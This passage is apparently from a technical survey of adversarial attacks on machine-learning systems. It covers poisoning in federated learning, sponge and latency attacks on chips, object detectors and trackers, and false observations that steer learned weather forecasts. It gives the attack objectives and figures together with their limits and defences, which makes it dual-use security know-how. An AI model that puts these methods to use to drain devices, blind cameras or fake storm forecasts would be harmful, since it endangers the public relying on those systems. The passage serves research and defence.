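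Homomorphic encryption has a similar effect, because it lets the server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Soomro and colleagues use it in their system, which reduced the similarity score to 0.07. But their auditor has to measure distances between updates, which isn't possible under an encryption scheme that permits only addition. The auditor could read the updates because it issues every gateway's keys, although Soomro and colleagues also state that it learns nothing about them. If it does read them, the gateways have to trust the auditor with their data instead of the server.

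Encryption is also slow. On a laptop processor, encrypting one number with a 2,048-bit key took 0.098 seconds. The detector's layers contain at least 41,000 parameters, so encrypting them one by one would take more than an hour per round, and most gateways have slower processors. Packing many numbers into one encrypted message reduces this time. Leaving out unimportant parameters, as Soomro and colleagues do, also reduces it.

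A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic message that proves a statement without revealing anything else, lets a server regain some ability to inspect updates. Each gateway proves that its hidden update is no longer than the limit, and the server rejects any update without a valid proof. Fenaux and colleagues describe this as efficient but give no timings. A whole similarity filter can also run on hidden updates, but it requires a long joint calculation by the gateways or several servers. Soomro and colleagues consider the existing systems for this too demanding for small devices.

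A less demanding option is for the server to apply secure aggregation within small groups of gateways and take the median of the group averages. This would hide each gateway's update only among those of the few others in its group. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, two attackers among 20 devices were enough to defeat a median of group averages.

The easiest check to restore with cryptography is therefore a limit on the length of each update, which has the same effect as norm clipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues found clipping sufficient against untargeted attacks from a few devices, but it gives little protection against a botnet operator who wants one kind of traffic to pass. Fine-tuning can help against such a targeted attack, and the server can apply it to the finished model without seeing any gateway's update. Together with clipping, fine-tuning raised the number of malicious devices an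 attacker needed from one in 20 to four in 20.

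## Case: inputs that drain a phone or slow a camera

In the three cases so far, the attacker tampered with data or updates that a system would combine or learn from. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker can leave the model unchanged and send it inputs that take more computation than usual, often without changing the answers. The extra computation drains the battery of a phone or wireless sensor and delays the results from a traffic camera.

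Many image networks do the same multiplications for every picture of a given size, so an attacker can't make them slower or use more energy by changing the picture. There are two main exceptions. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, and most object detectors sort through a number of boxes that varies from picture to picture.

### Chips that skip zeros

A layer's activations are the numbers it passes to the next layer. Many networks replace every negative activation with zero. Some accelerators, which are chips designed for neural networks, save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, since these add nothing to the result.

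If a share $z$ of the activations is zero, the energy for one input is roughly

$$E = E_0 + e\,N\,(1-z),$$

where $N$ is the number of multiplications, $e$ is the energy that each one takes, and $E_0$ is the energy that the chip uses regardless of zeros, for example to load the model's parameters from memory. Suppose first that $E_0$ is negligible. If an attacker finds an input that lowers the share of zeros from 60% to 20%, the non-zero share rises from 40% to 80% and the energy doubles. The most the attacker could achieve is a factor of 2.5, with no zeros left. If $E_0$ makes up half of the normal energy, the same fall in zeros raises the total by only 50%.

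The attack has no effect on a chip that doesn't skip zeros. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) generally carry out every multiplication. The same input can therefore drain one phone and leave another unaffected, depending on the chip and the software that runs the model.

Shumailov and colleagues introduced these inputs in 2021 and called them sponge examples. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, sponge examples raised the energy use and running time of language models about 30-fold, and increased a commercial translation service's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Most of the effect came from making the models read and write more text, not from removing zeros. The effect on image models was much weaker. A later team measured at most about 3% more energy use and could not reproduce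 the original results. Attackers may not need to design these inputs, because a uniform input, such as a single-colour picture, can also reduce the number of zeros.

Sponge poisoning removes zeros through training, so it affects every later input. In a simulation of a zero-skipping chip, an attacker who controlled 5% to 15% of the training updates raised energy use by up to 57%, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of normal. A variant that alters a finished model needs less than 1% of the training data but raises energy use by only 1.4% to 13.1%. A backdoor variant raises energy use only when the input contains a trigger, so a buyer who measures the model's power use on ordinary inputs won't notice it. Researchers have adapted sponge poisoning to models on phones and in mobile apps, and one group used it in federated learning to raise honest users' power consumption.

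How much an attack shortens battery life depends on the model's share of the device's energy use. If the model uses 20% of a phone's energy, a 57% increase in that use raises the total by about 11%, and a battery that lasted 20 hours lasts about 18. Battery life would fall more in a sensor that uses most of its energy to run the model. In one study of IoT sensing, an attack raised energy use to about four times normal. Pruning, which removes unimportant parts of a network, reduced it to about 1.3 times normal.

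Other networks save work by making a preliminary prediction after a few layers and running the remaining layers only if confidence in that prediction is low. In a test of an attack called DeepSloth, which the survey also covers, an IoT device ran the first layers and a cloud server ran the rest. The attack lowered the network's confidence so that at least 96% of pictures went to the cloud. Average latency rose to about 11 ms, from 0.5 ms on one dataset and 7.4 ms on another. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack also lowered accuracy by 75% to 99%, so it was not stealthy.

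### Spiking networks

Energy depends far more on the input in a spiking neural network, whose neurons exchange brief pulses instead of numbers. On a chip designed for such networks, like Intel's Loihi, a neuron that stays silent uses almost no energy, which makes these chips attractive for sensors that are always on. Each spike costs one synaptic operation for every connection it travels along. If neuron $n$ has $F_n$ outgoing connections and fires $s_n(x)$ times for input $x$, the energy is about

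$$E(x) = e \sum_n F_n\, s_n(x),$$

with $e$ at 23.6 trillionths of a joule on the first Loihi chip. The attacker looks for an input that makes more neurons fire while the network still gives the same answer.

In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) tested two versions of this attack on three networks. The first calculates a tailored change for each input, and the second applies one fixed pattern to all inputs.

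| Task | Operations, tailored change | Answers unchanged | Operations, fixed pattern | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.50× | 99.5% | 1.19× | 91% |
| Spoken digits | 1.61× | 99.9% | 1.24× | 73% |
| Hand gestures | 2.60× | 98.5% | 1.09× | 89% |

The tailored version is mostly of theoretical interest. An attacker would have to run a long calculation between the sensor and the chip for every input, and if the device did this, the calculation would probably use far more energy than the extra spikes. An attacker can compute the fixed pattern once, in about a minute, and then deliver it with a light in the camera's view or through an altered sensor driver. But the fixed pattern also changes between 9% and 27% of the answers, so its effect is not limited to energy use.

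For a device that recognises one gesture per second, Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimate that the fixed pattern would use an extra 70 joules a day, or about 7 watt-hours a year, roughly half a phone battery's capacity. Without the attack, the device would use about eleven times that much energy in a year, so the attack would shorten its battery life by less than a tenth. These figures are based on the chip's published energy per operation, not on measurements, and they leave out the power the chip uses when no neuron fires.

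### Too many boxes to compare

An attacker has much less room to increase the work done by an ordinary image network. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, the researchers behind the Phantom Sponges attack first tried to make an object detector's network do more work, and failed. They then targeted the step that follows the network.

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. It usually draws several overlapping boxes around the same object, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides this step into four tasks: discarding boxes with low scores, sorting the rest by score, calculating how much each pair overlaps, and deleting boxes that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one.

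The third task takes the most time. Comparing every pair of $n$ boxes takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. Real duplicates reduce the work, because a deleted box drops out of all later comparisons. An attacker therefore wants many small boxes that don't overlap. Detectors built on spiking networks use the same step. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) suggests that they may be even easier to overload, because they accumulate candidates over time and in bursts.

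To create such boxes, the attacker alters the picture so that patches of sky or road score just high enough to count as objects. In the form used for an attack called Groundswell, slightly simplified, the attacker seeks a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \Big[\max\big(0,\; \tau - p_c(x+\delta)\big) + \lambda\, w_c h_c\Big],$$

where $C$ is the set of boxes that the network proposes, $p_c$ is a box's score, $\tau$ is the score below which the detector discards it, and $w_c$ and $h_c$ are its width and height. Once a box has passed the threshold, raising its score further brings no benefit, so the attack moves on to creating more boxes. The second term keeps them small.

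In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) designed a single pattern that adds phantom objects to any picture while the detector still finds the real ones. Chen and colleagues' attack, Overload, instead calculates a separate change for each picture. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for cameras and robots, two versions of the widely used detector YOLOv5 normally took about 16.4 and 11.5 ms per picture. Under Overload, they took 13 and 11 times as long on average, or roughly 210 and 130 ms. The larger model can propose at most 25,200 objects, and the attack produced over 20,000 phantoms in more than 90% of the pictures.

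### Delay against stealth

*Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2026) introduces Groundswell and compares it with the earlier attacks on driving scenes. Most cars and pedestrians appear in the middle of these scenes, so Groundswell can leave a central band unaltered and place its phantoms in the sky and on the road. A wider band protects more real objects but leaves less room for phantoms. The table gives results for a small YOLOv5 model on a desktop graphics card.

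| Attack | Boxes to compare | Total time | Real objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| Groundswell, no protected band | 19,000 | 41.4 ms | 18.1% |
| Groundswell, medium band | 17,300 | 38.4 ms | 38.2% |
| Groundswell, wide band | 13,000 | 24.0 ms | 64.3% |
| Phantom Sponges, strongest setting | 18,900 | 39.8 ms | 18.0% |
| Phantom Sponges, stealthiest setting | 13,300 | 24.9 ms | 62.9% |
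| Overload, adapted to a fixed pattern | 15,400 | 31.0 ms | 4.5% |

In the strongest attack, the number of pairs to compare rises about 36,000-fold, but suppression takes only 18 times as long (30.7 ms instead of 1.7 ms) because a graphics card does many comparisons at once. Groundswell's main advantage over Phantom Sponges is that it cuts the attacker's computing time by about 80%. Both attacks lose nearly the same amount of stealth for a given increase in delay.

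That trade-off is unfavourable to the attacker. Xia and colleagues use 30 ms as the limit for self-driving cars. The version of Groundswell that keeps 64% of the real objects stays below this limit, and the versions that exceed it make the detector miss most of what is on the road. Missing 82% of the objects around a car is a worse problem than a delay of 26 ms. The delay was smaller on newer detectors, where the strongest setting raised the total time from 12.8 to 18.2 ms on YOLOv8 and from 15.3 to 20.9 ms on YOLOv11.

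The stealthy version preserves many real objects, but the detector also reports phantoms, so an operator could still notice hundreds of boxes suddenly appearing on a quiet street. Xia and colleagues tested the attack only digitally. They propose sticking the pattern onto the camera's lens or projecting it onto the road, but they tried neither. When they darkened the pictures slightly, the number of boxes fell from about 15,500 to 6,100, or to 9,600 if they had prepared the pattern for changes in brightness. Other researchers used a projector in an attack called DetStorm and reported delays of up to 8.1 seconds.

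### The same attacks on other hardware

Monteuuis and colleagues doubted that these attacks matter in practice. In *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), they introduced the testing framework EVADE and applied it to the four attacks with public code, including Phantom Sponges and Overload. They used 7 hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, 3 model export formats, a compressed number format and 3 datasets, and generated 114 sets of attacked pictures.

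Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that the attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form. The attacks failed on any YOLO version or model size other than the one they were designed for, so the attacker has to know exactly which model the camera runs. The fixed patterns of Phantom Sponges and a successor also failed on pictures from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road traffic. The attacks still worked after a change of file format, and Overload also worked with the compressed number format. Three defences from different categories each removed the effect of all four attacks on the number of boxes the detector reports.

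Monteuuis and colleagues timed suppression on each platform with artificial boxes and compared the times with limits of 100 to 500 ms. When suppression ran on a GPU, no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed those limits, partly because YOLOv5 proposes at most 25,000 boxes and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. On a CPU, suppression could take up to 2 seconds when YOLOv5 was attacked, but it stayed under 500 ms for YOLOv8.

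Groundswell's 41.4 ms is too slow if the car needs an answer within 30 ms, but acceptable if it can wait 100 ms. Overload's 210 ms on the Jetson is harder to reconcile with EVADE's results, because it exceeds the lower limit on a device with a GPU. Different settings may explain this. The original studies didn't state several settings that strongly affect the time, such as the score threshold and the version of suppression, and they let the detector report up to 30,000 objects, while the usual maximum is 300.

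EVADE provides good evidence that an attacker needs precise knowledge of the target, but little evidence that the defences save time. One of the three defences lowered the maximum number of reported boxes from 300 to 10. The detector then reported 6 to 8 boxes under attack, down from 152 to 300 and close to the 5 it reported on clean pictures. But the software applies this maximum after suppression, when it has already made all the comparisons, so the lower count doesn't show whether the defence saved time. EVADE also covers only one family of detectors and leaves out DetStorm, whose code was not public.

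### From the detector to the tracker

Some newer detectors don't need suppression, because they are trained to propose one box per object. Their network does the same work for every picture, so phantom boxes can't slow it down. But a camera that follows traffic also needs a tracker, which matches the boxes in each frame to the objects it is already tracking. With $T$ tracked objects and $D$ new boxes, the tracker fills in a table of $T \times D$ possible matches, then searches for the best combination. In the worst case, the search time grows with the cube of the larger number. Phantoms also accumulate, because a tracker usually keeps an object for 30 frames after it disappears.

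Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked three such detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin with a fixed pattern that changed each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal. In one series of tests, the detector RT-DETR reported 65 boxes per frame instead of 23, and tracking time rose from 3.1 to 6.8 ms. In the main series, total time with the common tracker ByteTrack rose by 9% to 47%, depending on the detector, but no frame missed the 33 ms deadline for 30 frames per second.

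The attack became severe only when each pixel could change by up to 32 steps. One combination of detector and tracker then took 13.5 times as long as normal and missed every deadline. Gu and colleagues call this a stress test and regard 8 steps as the realistic limit, since people don't notice changes of that size. They assume the attacker knows the model and can alter the picture between camera and detector, for example through a compromised driver. Someone with that access could also delete frames, although an operator would probably notice that sooner.

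An earlier attack, SlowTrack, did more damage to a tracker that took its input from a detector that still used suppression. On the same type of computer, the average number of tracked objects rose from about 20 to 1,678, and tracking time rose from 3.3 to 140 ms. A standard score for tracking accuracy fell from 57 to 1. As with Groundswell, the output was also unusable, so this would have been an availability attack even without the delay.

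### Limits on work, and what they throw away

The survey by Gu and colleagues proposes work budgets as a general defence. The operator sets a limit in advance on how much intermediate work one input may cause, such as how many boxes may go on to the next stage. The limit holds even if the operator doesn't recognise an attack.

The limit has to come before the computation-heavy stage. Suppose a detector proposes 8,000 boxes. A program that reports only the best 300 after suppression may already have made 32 million comparisons, while one that admits only the best 1,000 to suppression makes at most half a million. The survey calls the first limit an emission cap and the second an admission cap. The cap of 300 also limits what enters the tracker, but this protects the tracker only partly. If it receives 300 phantom boxes in each frame and keeps them for 30 frames, it could accumulate 9,000.

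Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues tested a cap on the number of boxes per frame passed to the tracker. With a cap of 10, the attack slowed the RT-DETR system by 1% instead of 8%. But on clean images the cap let through only 9.6 of the 22.8 boxes the detector found per frame on average. The system therefore lost 58% of its detections even without an attack, to prevent a slowdown that hadn't caused any missed deadlines. A cap of 40 kept 97% of the detections but barely reduced the slowdown. The cap worked better with YOLO26, which reports only about six boxes per frame. A cap of 10 kept 95% of its detections and reduced the slowdown from 17% to 10%.

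An attacker who knows about the cap can use it to hide an object. Suppose a camera keeps the ten boxes with the highest scores, and a pedestrian scores 0.62. Normally there are only six boxes, so the camera keeps the pedestrian. If the attacker adds ten phantoms that score 0.70 or more, the cap discards the pedestrian, and the system stays fast but reports no one on the crossing. The defence against an availability attack has then made a targeted attack possible, and the attacker didn't have to lower the pedestrian's score, as ordinary evasion would require. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that phantoms could outrank real objects, but they tested only an attacker who didn't know about the cap. They also tried a separate limit of three boxes for each region of the picture, which stops phantoms in the sky from displacing a pedestrian on the road, but an attacker would then need only three high-scoring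 phantoms in the pedestrian's own region.

*AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attacks a traffic-monitoring system in which a detector sends pictures of people to a face-recognition model and pictures of cars to a much larger model that reads number plates. Reading a plate takes about 32 times as much computation as recognising a face, so the attacker makes the detector report cars that are not there. The attack uses targeted evasion to make the system less available. For ten pictures, the number of plates to read rose from 6 to 9,315, and the system's speed fell from 0.578 to 0.006 pictures per second.

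When Li and colleagues limited each queue to 100 items, the system recovered to between 50% and 69% of its normal speed, but only because it dropped about 96% of the requests. They conclude that a monitoring system would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles during an attack. That assumes the queue drops real cars as often as phantoms, which they didn't measure. Nearly all the dropped requests in this test were phantoms, and whether a real car gets through depends on its place in the queue. Either way, the system would run at a reasonable speed but stop recording some of the traffic without warning the operator.

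Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, reject a fixed limit on the number of objects for a similar reason. A high limit lets phantoms through, and a low one discards real people in a crowd. They instead train the detector to ignore phantoms, and use the hardware to decide when it has learned enough. If comparing $n$ boxes takes $a n^2$ milliseconds and moving them between processors takes $b n$, then a system that must answer within $T$ and spends $T_0$ on the network can afford

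$$n_{\max} = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 4a\,(T - T_0)}}{2a}$$

boxes. (The paper's printed version omits the first term and has a minus sign under the root, so that more available time would allow fewer boxes.) Suppose 20 ms remain after the network has run, $a$ is one ten-millionth of a millisecond and $b$ is one thousandth. The system can then afford 10,000 boxes, with 10 ms for comparing and 10 ms for moving them. On small devices the comparisons are the bottleneck, and on powerful graphics cards the transfers are, so a faster card doesn't solve the problem.

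Wang and colleagues use adversarial training, in which the detector trains on attacked pictures labelled with the correct answers. They alter mainly the background, because phantoms appear most easily there, and aim to keep the number of boxes during an attack below $n_{\max}$. On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second.

The method also restores much of the accuracy that the attacks destroy, but it lowers accuracy when there is no attack. On a collection of everyday photographs, the score of a small YOLOv5 model on clean pictures fell from 73.3 to 68.9, while its score under the Phantom Sponges attack rose from 7.5 to 61.3. On driving scenes, the clean score fell from 50.7 to 34.6, and the score under attack rose only to 25.1. An operator of roadside cameras would therefore lose about a third of the detector's accuracy even if no attack ever occurred.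 The training also does not guarantee a limit on the number of boxes, as a cap does, so a new attack may still produce more than the hardware can handle.

### When a slow model becomes a failed system

Studies usually report how many times slower a model became, but that factor doesn't show whether the slowdown caused a problem. That depends on the slack, the time left between when a result is ready and when the system needs it. If a result is due at time $d$ and ready at time $f$, its slack is $S = d - f$ and its lateness is $\max(0, f - d)$.

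The pump detector described earlier takes 0.4 seconds to process a reading, and readings arrive every second, so it has 0.6 seconds of slack. If an attack doubles its processing time to 0.8 seconds, it still finishes before the next reading arrives. Gu and colleagues tested one system that took 3.1 times as long as normal under attack but still met every deadline because it was normally fast. Another took only 1.5 times as long but missed 70% of its deadlines, because its tracker also corrected for the camera's movement, which used most of the available time even without an attack. Slack doesn't protect a battery, since every extra operation uses energy whether or not the result is on time.

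A small delay can grow if inputs wait in a queue. A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers one every 33.3 ms. If Groundswell raises the processing time to 41.4 ms, each frame adds 8.1 ms to the backlog, and after a minute the results are almost 12 seconds out of date. If the attack then stops, the system needs about another 15 seconds to process the attacked frames still waiting. If the system skips frames instead of queuing them, its results stay current, but it processes only about 24 frames per second, which many applications can tolerate.

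Because pictures wait in a queue, an attack also slows the system for honest users. When Li and colleagues mixed a single attacked picture into 100, the system's speed fell by about half, from 0.66 to 0.32 pictures per second. Ordinary evasion would have affected only the altered picture. The slowdown was this large because the attacked picture produced almost a thousand plates to read. Capping the work done per picture would limit the slowdown.

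The outcome depends on what the system does when a result is late. A car may brake, reuse the last result or carry on without one. In a driving simulator, SlowTrack led to crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks, but that figure applies to one driving program and its way of handling late results. *Denial of Deadline* (Tavori, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes systems with a fallback. A fast model always answers in time, and a slower, more accurate one on a remote computer improves the answer if its result arrives before the deadline. If an attacker delays the remote result, the user still gets every answer on time, but the answers are less accurate.

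## Case: false observations that steer a learned weather forecast

To slow a camera, an attacker has to tamper with that camera's pictures. A weather model gives an attacker many more places to tamper, because its input comes from about a hundred satellites and from ground stations, balloons, aircraft and ships, run by organisations in many countries. The attacks in this case are targeted evasion of a trained model, whereas the attacks in the traffic case poison the model's training data.

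*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, Google's neural network for weather forecasting. GenCast forecasts more accurately than the best traditional system, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer.

### From instruments to a forecast

GenCast works on a grid with one point for every degree of latitude and longitude, 65,160 in all. Each point has values for temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities at several heights, so describing one moment takes more than 5 million numbers. Instruments are rarely exactly at grid points, so weather services first fill in the grid by data assimilation. They look for values that fit both the nearby measurements and a short forecast made from earlier data, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate.

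Suppose the short forecast for a grid point is 14 °C and a thermometer there reads 16 °C. If the thermometer's error variance is three times the forecast's, the forecast gets three times the weight and the grid value becomes 14.5 °C. A false reading one degree too high then raises the grid value by only a quarter of a degree.

GenCast takes two such grids, 12 hours apart, and predicts the grid for 12 hours later. It starts from random noise and removes it in 40 steps, guided by the two input grids. Each prediction then becomes input for the next, so a two-day forecast takes four rounds. A false value in the first input can therefore affect every later round.

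Repetition can enlarge an error or shrink it. An error that triples each round is 81 times as large after four rounds, while one that halves each round shrinks to a sixteenth of its size. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) tested six other models by adding random noise to their input. The error settled at a constant level in three (Aurora, Pangu-Weather and SFNO), while in GraphCast it grew exponentially at first. But a model whose error levels off after random noise may still be vulnerable to a deliberately calculated change.

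### The attacker's limits

Imgrund and colleagues assume an attacker who knows GenCast completely. This assumption is more plausible for weather forecasting than for a waterworks, because the developers of leading weather models generally publish them. An attacker without that knowledge would have to learn about the model from its forecasts, and if the service issues one every 12 hours, 1,000 queries would take about 500 days.

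Let $X^{t-1}$ and $X^t$ be the two input grids, $\delta^{t-1}$ and $\delta^t$ the attacker's changes to them, and $f$ the chain of predictions. The attacker seeks

$$\min_{\delta^{t-1},\,\delta^t} \; A\big(f(X^{t-1}+\delta^{t-1},\; X^t+\delta^t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_v = 0,\;\; \sigma_v \le \epsilon \;\text{ for every variable } v.$$

The function $A$ is small when the forecast is what the attacker wants. To create a false forecast of a storm over London, the attacker sets $A$ to minus the lowest wind speed forecast anywhere in the area, so minimising it raises the forecast wind at every grid point there. The changes to each variable must have a standard deviation $\sigma_v$ of at most $\epsilon$ and a mean $\mu_v$ of zero, so the attacker can't raise the temperature everywhere.

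Working backwards through all 40 noise-removal steps of every round would take too much computation. Imgrund and colleagues replaced the 40 steps with two and improved the changes over 50 repetitions, drawing new random noise each time. In a smaller test, a cruder one-step approximation had only 59% of the full attack's effect on wind and 34% of its effect on rain.

They derived $\epsilon$ from how much one satellite might contribute to the observation error. With about 100 satellites in use, the average contribution is more than 1%. They capped the increase in noise well below that, at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error (the typical gap between the short forecast and the final grid).

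Imgrund and colleagues also describe the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. This is easy to misread, because the attacker in their experiments made the changes after assimilation and could alter every value on the grid by a tiny amount. The experiments did not falsify any satellite's raw readings, so the study doesn't show that someone in control of one satellite could produce the required pattern on the grid. Imgrund and colleagues consider their limit on the changes conservative. They also expect future models to read raw observations directly, which would let an attacker calculate the false readings in the same way.

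### Invented storms and hidden ones

The researchers picked 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random time in 2022 for each. They altered the forecast model's input from two days before that time, trying to push the predicted wind, temperature or rain past a threshold for extreme weather. They based the threshold on the largest deviations from the seasonal average in past years. For comparison, they ran two attacks designed for other diffusion models, which also generate output by removing noise. AdvDM was meant to stop image generators from imitating painters, and DP-Attacker to disrupt robots.

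| | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in noise needed for an extreme forecast | about 0.08% | about 0.08% | below 0.05% |
| Average change at the 0.25% limit | +30.7 m/s | +24.6 °C | +221 mm in 12 hours |
| Chance of detection, new attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |
| Chance of detection, DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Chance of detection, AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |

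The detection figures apply to the amount of noise each attack needs to reach the threshold. Within the 0.25% limit, the older attacks never reached the threshold for wind or rain, and only DP-Attacker reached it for temperature. A real attacker would aim for changes much smaller than the largest ones, because a forecaster would hardly believe that a city will be 25 degrees warmer than expected.

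The researchers also hid three real events by altering the input two and a half days before each peak. In the altered forecasts, Cyclone Amphan (South Asia, 2020) lost its rain over the sea, and Hurricane Katrina (2005) made landfall away from New Orleans. The 2006 European heat wave also disappeared, but the attack overshot and produced a forecast of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, because the objective was to minimize the temperature rather than reach a believable one. These three chosen examples show that hiding an event is possible, but not how often it works.

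Steering a storm along a whole path is harder than changing the weather in one place. Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, tried this on GraphCast, which forecasts as many as 38 later grids from two input grids. They first calculated a false forecast that would make a standard storm tracker report the chosen path, then searched for inputs that would produce that forecast. In the first stage, on 285 cyclones, they matched 56% of the chosen paths, compared with 30% with the method of Imgrund and colleagues. That stage assumes an attacker who can edit the forecast directly, which requires much less skill than changing it through the observations.

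### Any wrong forecast, or a particular one

An untargeted attacker would maximise the distance between the altered forecast and the original, summed over the whole grid. An error over the South Pacific would count as much as one over London. A targeted attacker has to put the error in one place and give it the right direction. Neither Imgrund and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues ran an untargeted attack, so their results don't show how much easier one would be.

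Random noise is a poor substitute for an untargeted attack because it isn't chosen to do harm. Suppose, as a simple model, that a forecast depends equally on $n$ inputs, and each can change by a small amount $\epsilon$. An attacker who moves them all in the harmful direction gets an effect proportional to $n\epsilon$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their effect is typically proportional to $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$. The attack's effect is therefore larger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is over 2,000 for 5 million inputs. Real forecasts aren't this simple, but the model helps explain how changes far smaller than ordinary errors can produce a false storm in the forecast.

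Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, observed the same contrast in another model, FourCastNet. Random noise hardly changed its average forecast. By altering only the temperature near the ground, however, they largely succeeded in making its forecast for the next day resemble the weather five days ahead. They report that this change was 0.565 times the size of the random noise overall. But the noise affected all 20 of the model's variables and the attack only one, so each altered value changed about 2.5 times as much as it did under the noise.

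When Arif and colleagues confined the changes to part of South America, the forecast there changed but didn't match the intended temperatures. They suspect that the model mixes neighbouring regions, which dilutes a local change. An attacker who can falsify only local instruments may therefore be able to spoil a forecast but not control what it predicts.

In industrial systems, most published evasion results concern detectors that label network traffic or machine readings. Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, reviewed 50 studies, 28 of them on attacks. They don't mark results as targeted or untargeted, but the measure that each study used usually gives a good indication:

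| System | Result under attack | What the measure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector for industrial control | Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 0.03% | Any wrong label (untargeted) |
| Two intrusion detectors based on decision trees | Accuracy fell by 6 and 11 points | Any wrong label (untargeted) |
| Rule-based intrusion detector | Detection fell from 100% to 0% | Attacks that pass unnoticed (targeted) |
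| Intrusion detector for industrial control | 21% to 100% of malicious packets passed, depending on their type | Attacks that pass unnoticed (targeted) |

The most dramatic result, an accuracy of 0.03%, is also one of the least realistic. The attacker knew the whole model, as in half of the attack studies. If the detector's only labels are "normal" and "anomalous", an accuracy this low also means that it raises an alarm at nearly every normal reading, which a saboteur who wants to stay hidden would avoid. The rule-based detector failed against an attacker who saw only whether it raised an alarm, but that attacker needed about 600 rounds of practice.

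Alsaidlani and colleagues also list a fall from 95–99% to 30–40% in "SIEM systems", a term that normally means security monitoring. The figure comes from a study of SIEMS, an energy management system, so it isn't evidence about intrusion detectors.

### Readings that have to make sense

Someone attacking an image classifier can usually change each pixel independently, as long as the changes are small, but sensor readings have to obey physical laws. For example, a tank's water level can't jump by a metre in a second, and a pump that draws no current can't be moving water.

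The results for the intrusion detector in the last row of the table show how much such restrictions matter. The attackers had to produce valid packets with values in the permitted range that still did damage. All the reconnaissance packets, which only gather information, got past the detector, as did 81% of the packets that sent forged commands. Only 21% of the packets that injected false data got through, probably because the attacker could change less in them without spoiling their purpose. Restrictions don't always help this much. VAASI, an attack that keeps its false signals physically consistent, succeeded up to 85.5% of the time against industrial anomaly detectors, although the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Alsaidlani and colleagues found that most other attacks of this kind included no check that the altered readings were physically possible.

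Arif and colleagues constrained their attack by penalising extreme values and abrupt changes between neighbouring points. Without the second penalty, the altered region was visible as a patch. They also left wind and pressure unchanged, which they regard as stealthy because fewer variables look unusual. But temperature, wind and pressure depend on one another, so a temperature field that no longer fits the other two could reveal the attack.

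False readings also have to be consistent over time. A weather service issues a new forecast from new observations every few hours, so an attacker who invents a storm for Friday has to keep it in the forecast until people act on it. In a control system, a false reading also changes the conditions that later readings measure. If a false temperature reading makes a heater switch off, the room cools, and the attacker has to falsify the next reading by more to keep the heater off.

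### What comparing instruments can catch

In April 2026, someone apparently tampered with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. DL News reports that its readings rose sharply and soon fell again on the evenings of 6 and 15 April. On 15 April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the sensor suddenly showed a higher temperature than anywhere else in Paris, and an anonymous gambler who had bet on a high of 22 °C won $21,398. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that technicians from the French weather service examined the data and inspected the station. The service also filed a complaint with the airport police. The suspected attack involved no learned model, but it was targeted, because the gambler needed a specific temperature. A comparison with other stations exposed it, though apparently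 only after the bet had paid out.

A change within the noise is much harder to detect. If two neighbouring thermometers each have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C, and an operator who wants few false alarms might investigate only differences above 2.1 °C. That threshold would immediately reveal a false reading that is 5 °C too high, but not one that is 0.05 °C too high. If the attacker added the same 0.05 °C every time, the operator could find it by averaging about 1,800 pairs of readings, provided that the errors are independent and the thermometers normally agree. But someone attacking a weather forecast would calculate new changes for each forecast, so averaging the readings at one place wouldn't necessarily reveal them.

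Cross-checking therefore limits how far an attacker can move each reading, and it stops a targeted attack only if the attack needs larger changes than the checks allow. The attack on GenCast apparently needs changes far below that limit. Weather services compare observations with their neighbours and with a short-range forecast before or during assimilation, whereas Imgrund and colleagues inserted their changes afterwards. They argue that the existing checks would miss such small changes, but didn't test this.

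The test behind their detection figures only measures whether the grid contains more noise than usual. They gave the defender perfect knowledge of the usual amount, which no real weather service has. But the test ignores the pattern of the changes, and a calculated pattern may look quite unlike natural noise even if its overall size is normal. They also give no false-alarm rate, so the 3% is hard to interpret by itself. The comparison with the older attacks is more informative, because they used the same test on all three.

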